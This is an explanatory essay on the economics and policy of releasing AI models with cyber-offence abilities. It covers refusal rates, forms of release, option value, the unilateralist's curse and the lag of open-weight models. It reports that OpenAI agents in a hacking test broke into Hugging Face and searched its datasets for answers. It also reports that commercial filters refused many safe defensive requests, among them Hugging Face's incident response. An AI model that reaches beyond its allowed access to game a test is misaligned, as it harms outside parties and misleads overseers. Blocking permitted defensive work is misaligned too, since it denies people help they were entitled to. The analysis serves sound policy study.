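# Releasing Dual-Use AI Models: Why Future Misuse Is Hard to Price

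## What a dual-use capability is and what it means to release one

A dual-use capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that can be used both to protect and to harm. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text and other data. Some recent models can find mistakes in software code that would let an intruder in, which helps maintainers repair the software and attackers break into it. A company that releases such a model gives it to both groups, in proportions that the company can influence but not control. The benefits start immediately, while any harms come later, result from the decisions of strangers, and fall mostly on people who had no part in the release.

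### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose the keypad on the street door of a block of flats has a design mistake that lets anyone open the door without the code by holding down two particular keys for ten seconds. That mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone can use to make a thing do what its owner forbids. It may exist for years without hurting anyone. Whoever notices it still has work to do, such as finding out which keys matter and whether the trick works on every unit. Once they have a routine that opens the door every time, they have an *exploit*. In software, an exploit is working code, so an attacker can copy it and run it against thousands of machines.

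The manufacturer fixes the flaw with a *patch*, which for software is a corrected version of the program and for the keypad is a new circuit board. A patch protects only the doors that have it. Burglars who hear of the new board also learn that something is wrong with the old ones, so a landlord who puts off the repair may be worse off than before. For this reason, the security firm Irregular suggests in *Navigating Dual-Use* that a model might refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but still help with older ones that should already be patched on most systems. A flaw that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about has no patch, and security researchers call it a *zero-day*.

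A model can help at any point along this path, and how much its help matters depends on how far along it brings the user. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) splits each of 430 tasks, built from known vulnerabilities, into three requests. The first asks for an analysis that explains the flaw, the second for a proof of concept that shows the flaw is real (for instance, by making the program crash), and the third for the exploit. Security experts graded each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher grades for those that left less work before a break-in. To check the grades, the researchers gave two models a finished proof of concept and asked for an exploit. Having the proof of concept raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks at grade 4, and from 14 to 17 out of 24 at grade 3. On nine tasks that the researchers added at grade 1, neither model produced an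 exploit.

### Dual use, harmful use and accidents

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, treats cybersecurity work with language models as inherently dual-use, because the skill that finds a weakness for an attacker can also help a defender find and patch it first. Other abilities are much more useful for either harm or defense. Irregular gives the example of a request for code that encrypts large parts of a file system by a non-standard method. Such a request is usually for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and seldom for privacy. The difference is one of degree, since a company might want imitation ransomware to test its backups, but it matters for policy. Blocking the ransomware request would affect few honest users, while blocking every request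 to find flaws would hinder all the security professionals who fix them.

*Misuse harm* is damage that a person causes on purpose with a model's help. It excludes accidents, in which a model does damage that nobody wanted. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to the developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI described them as pursuing the test problem without malicious intent. On that account, the break-in was an accident. Preventing such accidents is largely up to the developer, who can build a better-sealed test, whereas misuse depends on the choice of someone the developer may never have heard of.

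### Why a defender's request looks like an attacker's

A request such as "Find the security flaws in this program" may come from the program's author or from someone who copied the code, and the correct answer is the same for both. A model usually receives only the text of the request. A locksmith has a similar problem when a caretaker asks whether a keypad lock opens without the code, because a burglar would ask the same thing, but the locksmith can at least look at the caretaker and call the landlord.

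Asking users for a reason is of limited help because an attacker can supply one. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes refusal methods that block harmless defensive work and let malicious requests through when the user disguises the intent. Irregular points out that a user can also split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent.

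Hugging Face ran into the first kind of failure during the July break-in. Its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands to commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the requests. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines and finished the job in hours, when they would have expected it to take days.

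Tests by Saebo and colleagues suggest that this was not an isolated case. Five of seven commercial models refused every request that the researchers classed as risky, but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. They blocked all the risky requests by refusing every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including 157 requests for proofs of concept from the two lower grades. Adding a plausible context, such as a lab assignment or a job on a security team, did not reliably help. With that context, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra helped with more risky ones.

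A developer who regards every proof of concept as dangerous would count those 157 refusals as correct. Any two of the experts gave a proof of concept the same grade only 52.5% of the time, and agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. If specialists who can study the finished demonstration disagree that often, a filter that has to decide in seconds will make mistakes under any policy.

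A *safeguard* is any measure that stops or detects misuse. Developers train models to refuse some requests, check who holds an account, and run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. Irregular lists options between simply answering a request and refusing it, such as answering while monitoring the user or answering only after an identity check. A *jailbreak* is a way to get around a safeguard.

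### The forms of release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms of access are enough to discuss most questions about misuse.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and systems | All use | The whole model |
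| Gated access | People and organisations it has approved | Use on its servers, by customers it knows | One customer's access, or everyone's |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone who opens an account | Use on its servers, mostly by strangers | Accounts, particular abilities, or the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with computers able to run it | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | Nothing that others have already copied |

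Even the top row carries some risk, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in internal use. A model could also be stolen, and the stolen copy would be like an open-weight release that nobody had prepared for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

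Gated access depends on how well the developer vets applicants. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used gated access in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and suppliers of critical software. The Frontier Model Forum lists ways that vetting defenders can fail: applicants forge credentials, people change jobs, and some insiders at honest organisations are dishonest. Strict vetting also shuts out small organisations that lack the staff to complete it.

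In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms on the same day: Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved defenders. In Fable, classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects to an older, weaker model, while Mythos answers the cybersecurity requests itself. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to err on the side of caution and reported that they step in during fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic to both versions for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that a user spreads over many requests. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos open to organisations that apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

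After the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models and later restored it. It could do this because customers use the models through servers and never hold a copy. Suspending access only stops new answers, so a working exploit that a user had already obtained would keep working until someone patched the flaw.

A developer cannot shut off a model after releasing its weights. Hosting sites can delete the model, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it, and the developer cannot make people install a corrected version. Safeguards are also easier to remove, for instance by retraining the model on harmful examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this as an international problem because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them. Results from Saebo and colleagues suggest that releasing weights also leaves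 out safeguards that commercial models rely on. Of 5,614 refusals by the commercial models, 99.5% came from the provider's filters and fallbacks rather than the model itself. Such filters stay on the provider's servers when somebody downloads the weights. The three open-weight models in the study refused at most ten requests out of 1,290 and completed roughly six in ten of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

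Open weights also have large benefits. They let researchers inspect a model, and they let people with little money adapt one to a neglected language or a local need. Users can also run the model on their own hardware, so nobody else sees their data. Hugging Face valued this privacy during its investigation because the stolen passwords in its logs stayed on its own systems, though an attacker gets the same privacy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so the choice between open and closed release concerns very capable systems.

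### Expected value and externality

A decision to release depends on harms that may or may not happen. These are usually quantified by their *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. In the faulty keypad example, with invented figures, there might be a 2% chance in a given year that a burglar uses the fault to empty a flat, at a loss of $30,000, and a 10% chance that a thief uses it to steal a $1,000 bicycle. The expected harm is 0.02 × $30,000 + 0.10 × $1,000, or $700 a year. Most years would bring no loss, and none would bring a loss of exactly $700, but the figure is still useful because it shows that a $400 replacement board is worth buying. The estimate is only as good as the two probabilities used to calculate it. An insurer can base those on long records of burglaries, but no such record exists for a model with a new ability.

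An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose the manufacturer sold the keypad to the landlords of 200 similar buildings, and could have corrected the design beforehand for $40,000. The uncorrected keypads produce an expected loss of 200 × $700, or $140,000, in the first year alone. The tenants, who neither made nor bought the keypads, bear that loss. Skipping the correction saves the manufacturer $40,000 but leaves everyone combined $100,000 worse off.

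A model developer and its paying customers are in the same position as the manufacturer and the landlords, and the clinic whose records an attacker steals is in the same position as the tenants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. Outsiders can also benefit. A volunteer who uses a model to repair a widely used program protects millions of people who will never pay the volunteer or the developer. A developer that looked only at its own accounts would miss both the harm to the clinic and the benefit to those people.

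### Two senses of pricing a harm

To *price* a harm can mean to estimate its expected cost in advance, as with the $700. It can also mean to make somebody pay that cost, for example through a court judgment or an insurance premium. One can happen without the other. Everyone might accept the figure of $140,000, but the tenants would still pay it if no law or contract made the manufacturer pay. Or a court might order the manufacturer to repay a burgled tenant $30,000 even though nobody had ever worked out the odds. In that case, the manufacturer had no figure to compare with the cost of the $40,000 correction when it could still have made it.

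AI misuse is hard to price in both senses, estimating the risk and charging for the damage. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers care about risk but rarely define their safety limits as amounts of it, because future risks are too uncertain to estimate reliably. They measure what a model can do instead. Charging for damage requires knowing whose model caused it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear who should answer for an open-weight model that someone else has altered. Even the victim may not know whose model was used. When Hugging Face published its account of the July break-in, it could not tell whether the intruder had used a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, and the agents turned out to be OpenAI's own.

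## The asymmetry between releasing a model and holding it back

A developer can err by releasing a model too early or too late. There are at least four asymmetries between these mistakes, though people who argue for caution often speak of only one. They concern whether the developer can undo the decision, when its benefits and harms arrive, whom they affect, and whether anyone notices them. Not all of these asymmetries favour caution, and some hardly apply unless the model's weights are made public.

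### Four asymmetries

The best-known difference is *reversibility*. A developer can end a delay whenever it likes. In 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model without giving a new date, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* reported speculation that the wait could last weeks. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, that August. Once the weights are public, however, the developer cannot recall them. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights with many corporate signatories, concedes this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also warns that later improvements can make an open model much more capable than its safety tests showed, so the developer may not know exactly what it has released.

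This asymmetry mostly disappears when users reach the model through the developer's servers, whether access is gated or public, because the developer can switch the model off. Switching it off does not undo what users have already done with it. A delay can also have permanent effects. If a clinic loses its records to an attack that a withheld model would have helped it prevent, releasing the model a month later does not bring them back.

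Customers benefit from a new model on the first day, while misuse may take months to develop. For example, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running its open-weight model Kimi K3, so few attackers could run it themselves at first. More will be able to as hardware gets cheaper. This delay makes harm easy to underrate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies in a mathematical model with an illustrative discount rate of 35% a year. At that rate, damage two years after release counts for about half as much as damage on the first day. The difference in timing affects every form of release, but a developer that serves the model itself can cut the later harms short. In cybersecurity, the harm can also come first, because an exploit works at once and a repair helps only after people install it.

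Releasing a model and holding it back also differ in who gains and who loses. A developer that doesn't have to pay for the damage from misuse has a reason to release too much, but Commey points out that it can also have selfish reasons to release too little. Controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent. Open release can undercut a competitor's product or establish a technical standard, while misuse harms strangers. The form of release also changes which outsiders benefit. Under gated access, a small clinic that isn't on the approved list depends on someone with access to find and fix the flaws in its software. Open weights are available to both the clinic and its attackers, though the clinic needs the staff and computers to use them.

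The last asymmetry is visibility. People who lose access to a useful model know what they have lost and can complain. Hugging Face published an account of the filters that blocked its investigation in July, whereas an attacker stopped by the same filters would have had no reason to publish anything. TDWI's *The Double-Edged Problem*, an explainer from an education group for data professionals, argues that this puts steady pressure on developers to restrict less, which is right in some cases but not others.

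However, release also prevents attacks that nobody sees. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, and nobody can say how many of them an attacker would otherwise have used. What developers can see also depends on how they release a model. Those who serve it themselves can count the requests they block, while those who release open weights see neither the attacks nor the vulnerabilities people fix with the model. When a developer keeps a model for internal use, outsiders may not know there is anything to complain about.

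### Why waiting can have a value of its own

Of the four, reversibility has the most developed theory, which began with the preservation of wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in another paper of the same year, showed that ordinary cost-benefit calculations leave something out when a choice is permanent and better information is on its way. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the argument for an owner who must decide how much of a tract to develop. It rests on five premises:

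1. The owner chooses twice, once now and once later. Because benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, the best choice is always all or nothing.
2. Development is permanent. Land that the owner develops now will still be developed in the later period.
3. The owner knows what development would bring now, but not what development or preservation would bring later.
4. The owner learns the later values before making the second choice.
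5. The owner learns them even if nobody develops the land.

To apply this to AI, replace the land with an unreleased model and development with publishing its weights. Let *R* be the value of having the model out in the later period and *W* the value of still holding it back. Someone who ignores the coming information works out the average of each and picks the higher, which gives max(E[*R*], E[*W*]), where E stands for the expected value. Someone who waits for the information can pick the better option in each case as it turns out, which gives E[max(*R*, *W*)]. The second figure can never be lower than the first, and the difference between them is the *option value* of waiting:

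option value = E[max(*R*, *W*)] − max(E[*R*], E[*W*])

Even if releasing looks better on average, the developer should wait unless the immediate gain from releasing exceeds the option value. This holds even for a developer who is indifferent to risk, because both figures are averages. The option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting (Fisher 1997, *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*).

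Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of Mexico and might one day yield a cheaper crop. In their partly hypothetical figures, developing the land is expected to bring future benefits of $3.111 billion, and preserving it $0.763 billion. The option value is $0.328 billion, so the owner should preserve the land unless developing it brings at least that much extra in the first period.

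The proof covers all-or-nothing choices, and publishing weights is close to one, since a developer can't publish half a model and later take it back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect extends more widely than economists had generally recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### A two-period example

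Suppose a model brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 60 per period. The expected value of releasing the model for one period is therefore 10 − 0.10 × 60 = 4.

| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0 | 9 | 9 |
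| Release on servers, learn the truth, withdraw if harmful | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The 9 in the second period comes from a 90% chance of a safe model worth 10 and a 10% chance of a harmful one, which the developer keeps off the market and gets nothing from. Publishing the weights has a positive expected value, so a developer who compared it only with never releasing would publish them, but waiting is slightly better. A release that the developer can withdraw is much better than both, because the developer gets the benefits of the first period and avoids the harm in the second.

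Economists use "option value" for two different quantities. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, given that one waits, from the net value of waiting with learning included. In the example, the value of learning is 5, because it raises the value of waiting from 4 to 9. The net advantage of waiting over publishing is only 1, because waiting gives up the 4 that the model would have produced in the first period.

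That advantage depends on the chance of harm. At 5%, publishing at once would yield 14 and waiting 9.5. The two policies break even at 1 in 11, or about 9%, and publishing has a negative expected value above 1 in 6, or about 17%. Between those points, a developer who checked only whether an open release had a positive expected value would approve it, even though waiting would be better. The range is narrow enough that the developer would need a fairly good estimate of the risk to know that it fell there.

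### Objections to waiting

One drawback of waiting is that people can't use the model during the delay. The example counts their use in the benefit of 10, but a larger benefit would change the answer. If the model were worth 12 in the first period, perhaps because maintainers had a backlog of flaws to repair, publishing would yield 10 and be better than waiting. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that holding back open models because of speculative risks keeps the most capable models behind paywalls.

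In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) assign a penalty to every week that a developer keeps a new model from the public. The higher the penalty, the shorter the best delay. They could not observe the penalty, so they tried a range of values and settled on one where the choice was not obvious. A developer with a real model has the same difficulty, because it can estimate its lost sales but not the break-ins that customers would have prevented with the model.

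A deeper objection is that developers learn much of what matters only once people use a model. Fisher and Hanemann call their fifth premise "a very important assumption" and think it reasonable for wild plants because botanists can study a plant without destroying its habitat. Developers can also study a model before release. OpenAI, for instance, retrained gpt-oss for harmful purposes before publishing it, to see what attackers might do. But no laboratory test includes everyone who will try to misuse a model.

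If the developer learns nothing while waiting, the delay is worth 4, while publishing at once is worth 8. Most cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the delay has some chance of revealing the truth, and otherwise the developer releases the model knowing no more than before. The delay beats publishing at once only if that chance is above 80%, so a developer that proposes to wait should be able to say what it expects to find out and how.

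None of this favors open weights over a served release. If the developer learns whether the model is harmful by seeing it used, a served release (the policy with a value of 13) also provides that use, and the developer can still act on what it learns. The developer may learn less than it would from an open release, because vetted customers behave differently from criminals and filters block some of the most informative experiments. But it would have to learn much less for the served release to lose its advantage.

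That advantage also depends on the withdrawal working. Copying can undermine it, and so can *distillation*, using one model's outputs to help train another. Microsoft describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique, which makes it hard to forbid outright. Commey lists theft, leaks and access bought through intermediaries as other routes to a similar ability. If half the damage continues in the second period after the developer withdraws a harmful model, the value of the served release falls from 13 to 10, which is still better than waiting. Waiting becomes better only when more than two-thirds of the damage continues.

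Finally, a rival may release a similar model anyway. If the rival's model is an exact substitute and comes out today, waiting prevents no harm. Developers who make this argument often overlook that their own release would then add no benefit either. In practice, substitutes are inexact and some people can get them sooner than others. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to the same ability. A state agency may have several routes, while a small hospital or an amateur criminal may have none. Withholding might then stop the amateur but not the state, and leave the hospital worse off against both.

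When Commey ran 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them. Early access for selected defenders, followed by public release, was best in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in the rest. Widening the ranges of the assumptions raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%. Because the shares depend on which ranges the analyst tries, Commey warns that they are not probabilities. They still make it hard to defend a rule that one form of release is always best. The calculation treats irreversibility as a fixed penalty for publishing weights and leaves out the possibility that a developer changes its mind after learning something.

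### The unilateralist's curse

The example assumed a single developer with a correct estimate of the risk. In reality, several developers may have similar models, and each makes its own estimate. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the European think tank CFG, observes that each developer decides whether to release open weights solely on its own judgement, with no shared standards. If any one of them can make the ability available, the most optimistic developer effectively decides for all of them.

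Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any one of several developers can release a model alone, too many releases happen even if every developer is honest, unbiased and concerned only with the common good. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

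In their model, each of *N* agents estimates an action's value as its true value, *V*, plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, the probability that at least one agent acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose that publishing a model has a true value of −1, and that each developer independently estimates this value with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release worthwhile. With two developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 29%. It rises to about 50% with four and 82% with ten, even though no developer is more reckless than before. Irreversibility makes this worse. A developer who hosted the model on a server could withdraw it when the harm became apparent, but open weights can't be recalled, so one developer's mistake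 is permanent whatever the other nine decide.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could share their evidence before deciding, though sharing some of it may be dangerous. Each could also ask what the release would be worth if every other developer had considered it and decided against it. In one version of their mathematical model, where good and bad actions are equally common, four agents using this reasoning should each act only when their estimate of the action's value is above 1, rather than above 0. Developers could also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until participants at a conference the following February agreed on guidelines.

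Critics doubt that the unilateralist's curse is much of a problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, lists people who did good by defying the majority, such as the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call "embarrassing for our argumentation". They reply that people remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some excess of unilateral action.

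Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the argument is correct but often unimportant, because institutions already compensate for the curse. For example, a researcher can safely pass on a doubtful new drug because it must go through years of trials before it reaches patients. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. By his reasoning, how much the curse matters for open weights depends on what checks exist between an optimistic developer and the public.

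The percentages also depend on assumptions that AI developers may not meet. If they all rely on the same tests and experts, their errors will be similar. If all ten make the same error, the chance of a mistaken release stays at 16%. Developers also have commercial motives. In the two-period example, a developer that received all the benefits and paid for a tenth of the damage would value publishing at 18.8, against 9 for waiting. It would publish even with a perfectly accurate estimate of the risk, so sharing evidence would not stop it from publishing.

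Requiring every member of a group to consent creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member then decides and the group acts too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. In the 2013 version, they add that a norm of deferring to the group can strengthen groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel whose members would otherwise break ranks. An agreement among a few AI companies to hold back open weights could have that effect, since it would also protect them from competition from free models. Bostrom and colleagues consider extending the vote to everyone the decision would affect, which for a model that finds software flaws would include almost everyone who uses a computer.

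## How much harm a single release adds

Attackers use whatever model they can get, so a release does not cause all the harm that people later do with the model. *Added harm*, often called marginal risk, is the difference between two worlds:

added harm = harm with the release − harm without it

Suppose someone publishes the trick for opening the faulty keypad, and burglars use it on 20 flats in the following year. If they would have broken into 15 of those flats with a crowbar anyway, publishing the trick added five burglaries. The 15 is a guess about what would have happened if the trick had stayed secret, which analysts call the *baseline*. Two people who agree on everything a model can do may still disagree about how much harm its release adds because they assume different baselines.

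### What belongs in the baseline

The baseline has to include the tools that attackers already have. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that, without using models such as Claude Mythos, researchers could already find many of the flaws those models were finding. An attacker with the same tools and skill would gain less from Mythos than its test scores suggest. But the comparison covers only the search for flaws, and existing tools may help much less with writing exploits.

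An estimate of the harm a release adds also has to account for experts an attacker could hire instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", its simulated company network. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, that comes to $2,000. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length attempt by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, cost about $46 but stalled around step 11. A gang that already employs experts would save a little money on the early steps, while someone who knows no such expert might go from no attack to a partial one. Added harm is therefore a sum over many attackers, each with a different baseline.

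The baseline should also include other models that are already public, models that other developers would publish later, and the defences that people would have built in the meantime.

This way of judging open models goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
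2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to that risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that the research could not establish how much open models added to what existing technology already allowed. Many of the studies had skipped steps, which explained some of their disagreement.

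Others soon applied the same test. In its 2024 report on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, compared open models with existing alternatives and recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared a version it had deliberately made harmful with open models already available for download, and found that the harmful version was not substantially more capable. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked forecasters to compare a world without further AI progress to one in which public models help many more hackers build very powerful exploits.

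People can easily misuse this test by treating a lack of evidence that open models add harm as proof that they add none, or by applying a finding from 2024 to later models and tools.

### How a rival's arrival limits the total

Suppose that unrestricted access to a model would add $6 billion of harm a year compared with a world that had nothing like it. The figure is invented, though it falls within the $1–10 billion a year that Halstead and Righetti's risk model gives for one kind of attack alone. Suppose also that another developer will publish an equally capable open model in five months, whatever the first developer does. The release then adds

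$6 billion × 5/12 = $2.5 billion.

From the sixth month on, attackers have the same ability whether or not the first model was released. The harm continues at $6 billion a year, but the first release no longer adds to it. Attackers may need time to learn to use a model, which postpones the harm. This delay hardly changes the total harm the release adds, provided they would have needed just as long to learn the rival's model.

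The answer is more sensitive to the assumption that the rival's model is a full substitute and that its arrival date is fixed.

| Situation | Added harm |
|---|---|
| An equally capable open model is already public | $0 |
| One arrives after five months | $2.5 billion |
| A model that supports two-thirds of the harm arrives after five months, and a full equal after eleven | $3.5 billion |
| An equal arrives after five months, but would have taken eight without the release | $4 billion |
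| An equal arrives after five months, but defenders have lost time to prepare, so harm runs $1 billion higher for a year afterwards | $3.5 billion |

In the third row, the release still adds $2 billion a year for the six months in which attackers would otherwise have had only the weaker model. The fourth row covers a rival that learns from the released model, for instance by distillation. When a developer points to how quickly rivals catch up, some of that speed may come from its own release.

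### Counting costs for 6 to 12 months

In an appendix to their report, Halstead and Righetti use this kind of reasoning to argue that AI companies should count expected costs over about 6 to 12 months when they set capability thresholds for misuse. These thresholds are the levels of ability that call for safeguards or delay.

Open models appeared to be about six months behind the best closed ones. Once an open model matches a closed one, attackers can switch to it and remove its safeguards, so the closed model's safeguards no longer prevent much misuse.

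The other reason concerns regulation. Many rules apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of calculations, such as 10²⁵. Each year, better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2 to 6, so developers can soon match today's best models while staying below the limit. Halstead and Righetti expect some to do so in less than a year. Whether they can depends on how far above the limit the best model is. If its training took three times the limit, matching it while staying below the limit would take about 7 months if methods improve sixfold a year, but about 19 months if they improve twofold. Halstead and Righetti add that governments may relax the limits, and that developers may train models in countries without any.

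Both reasons depend on other people continuing to release models without effective safeguards. One company choosing its own policy can reasonably expect this, but a government that could change what other developers do would have no reason to accept the same cut-off. The 6 to 12 months also apply only to when an attack happens. An attack in the fourth month may cost a hospital money for years, and all of that cost counts if the attack would not otherwise have happened.

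### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between closed and open models is now one of the better-measured quantities in this subject, at least for hacking. In July 2026 AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill at a level between technically minded beginner and expert, and models get five attempts at each task. The second is a simulated network, such as The Last Ones, where the model starts with a foothold and has to plan and carry out the whole attack. AISI gives less weight to the networks because it has few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls there lacks hacking skill or fails to keep to a long plan.

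AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 separately. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the available milestones, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Combining several tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

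The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

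It also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which may matter more for misuse than the average because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If the true success rate were 10% and attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. A real company would have some protection that the simulation lacks, since The Last Ones has no active defenders and failed attempts set off no alarms.

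Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. The company's own scores, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, imply that the model had roughly caught up with Claude Mythos 5 in finding flaws but still lagged in exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws and trigger them, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's result but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

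*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to do this. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in such a finding, but CAISI, which has no models to sell, had already ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September. Irregular reached a similar result in October. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other openly available model it had tested, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

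The newest result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and neither completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the level of ability open to everyone had risen. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index built by the research group Epoch AI and found a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3. Where testers could name closed models of similar ability, the lags were as follows:

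| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
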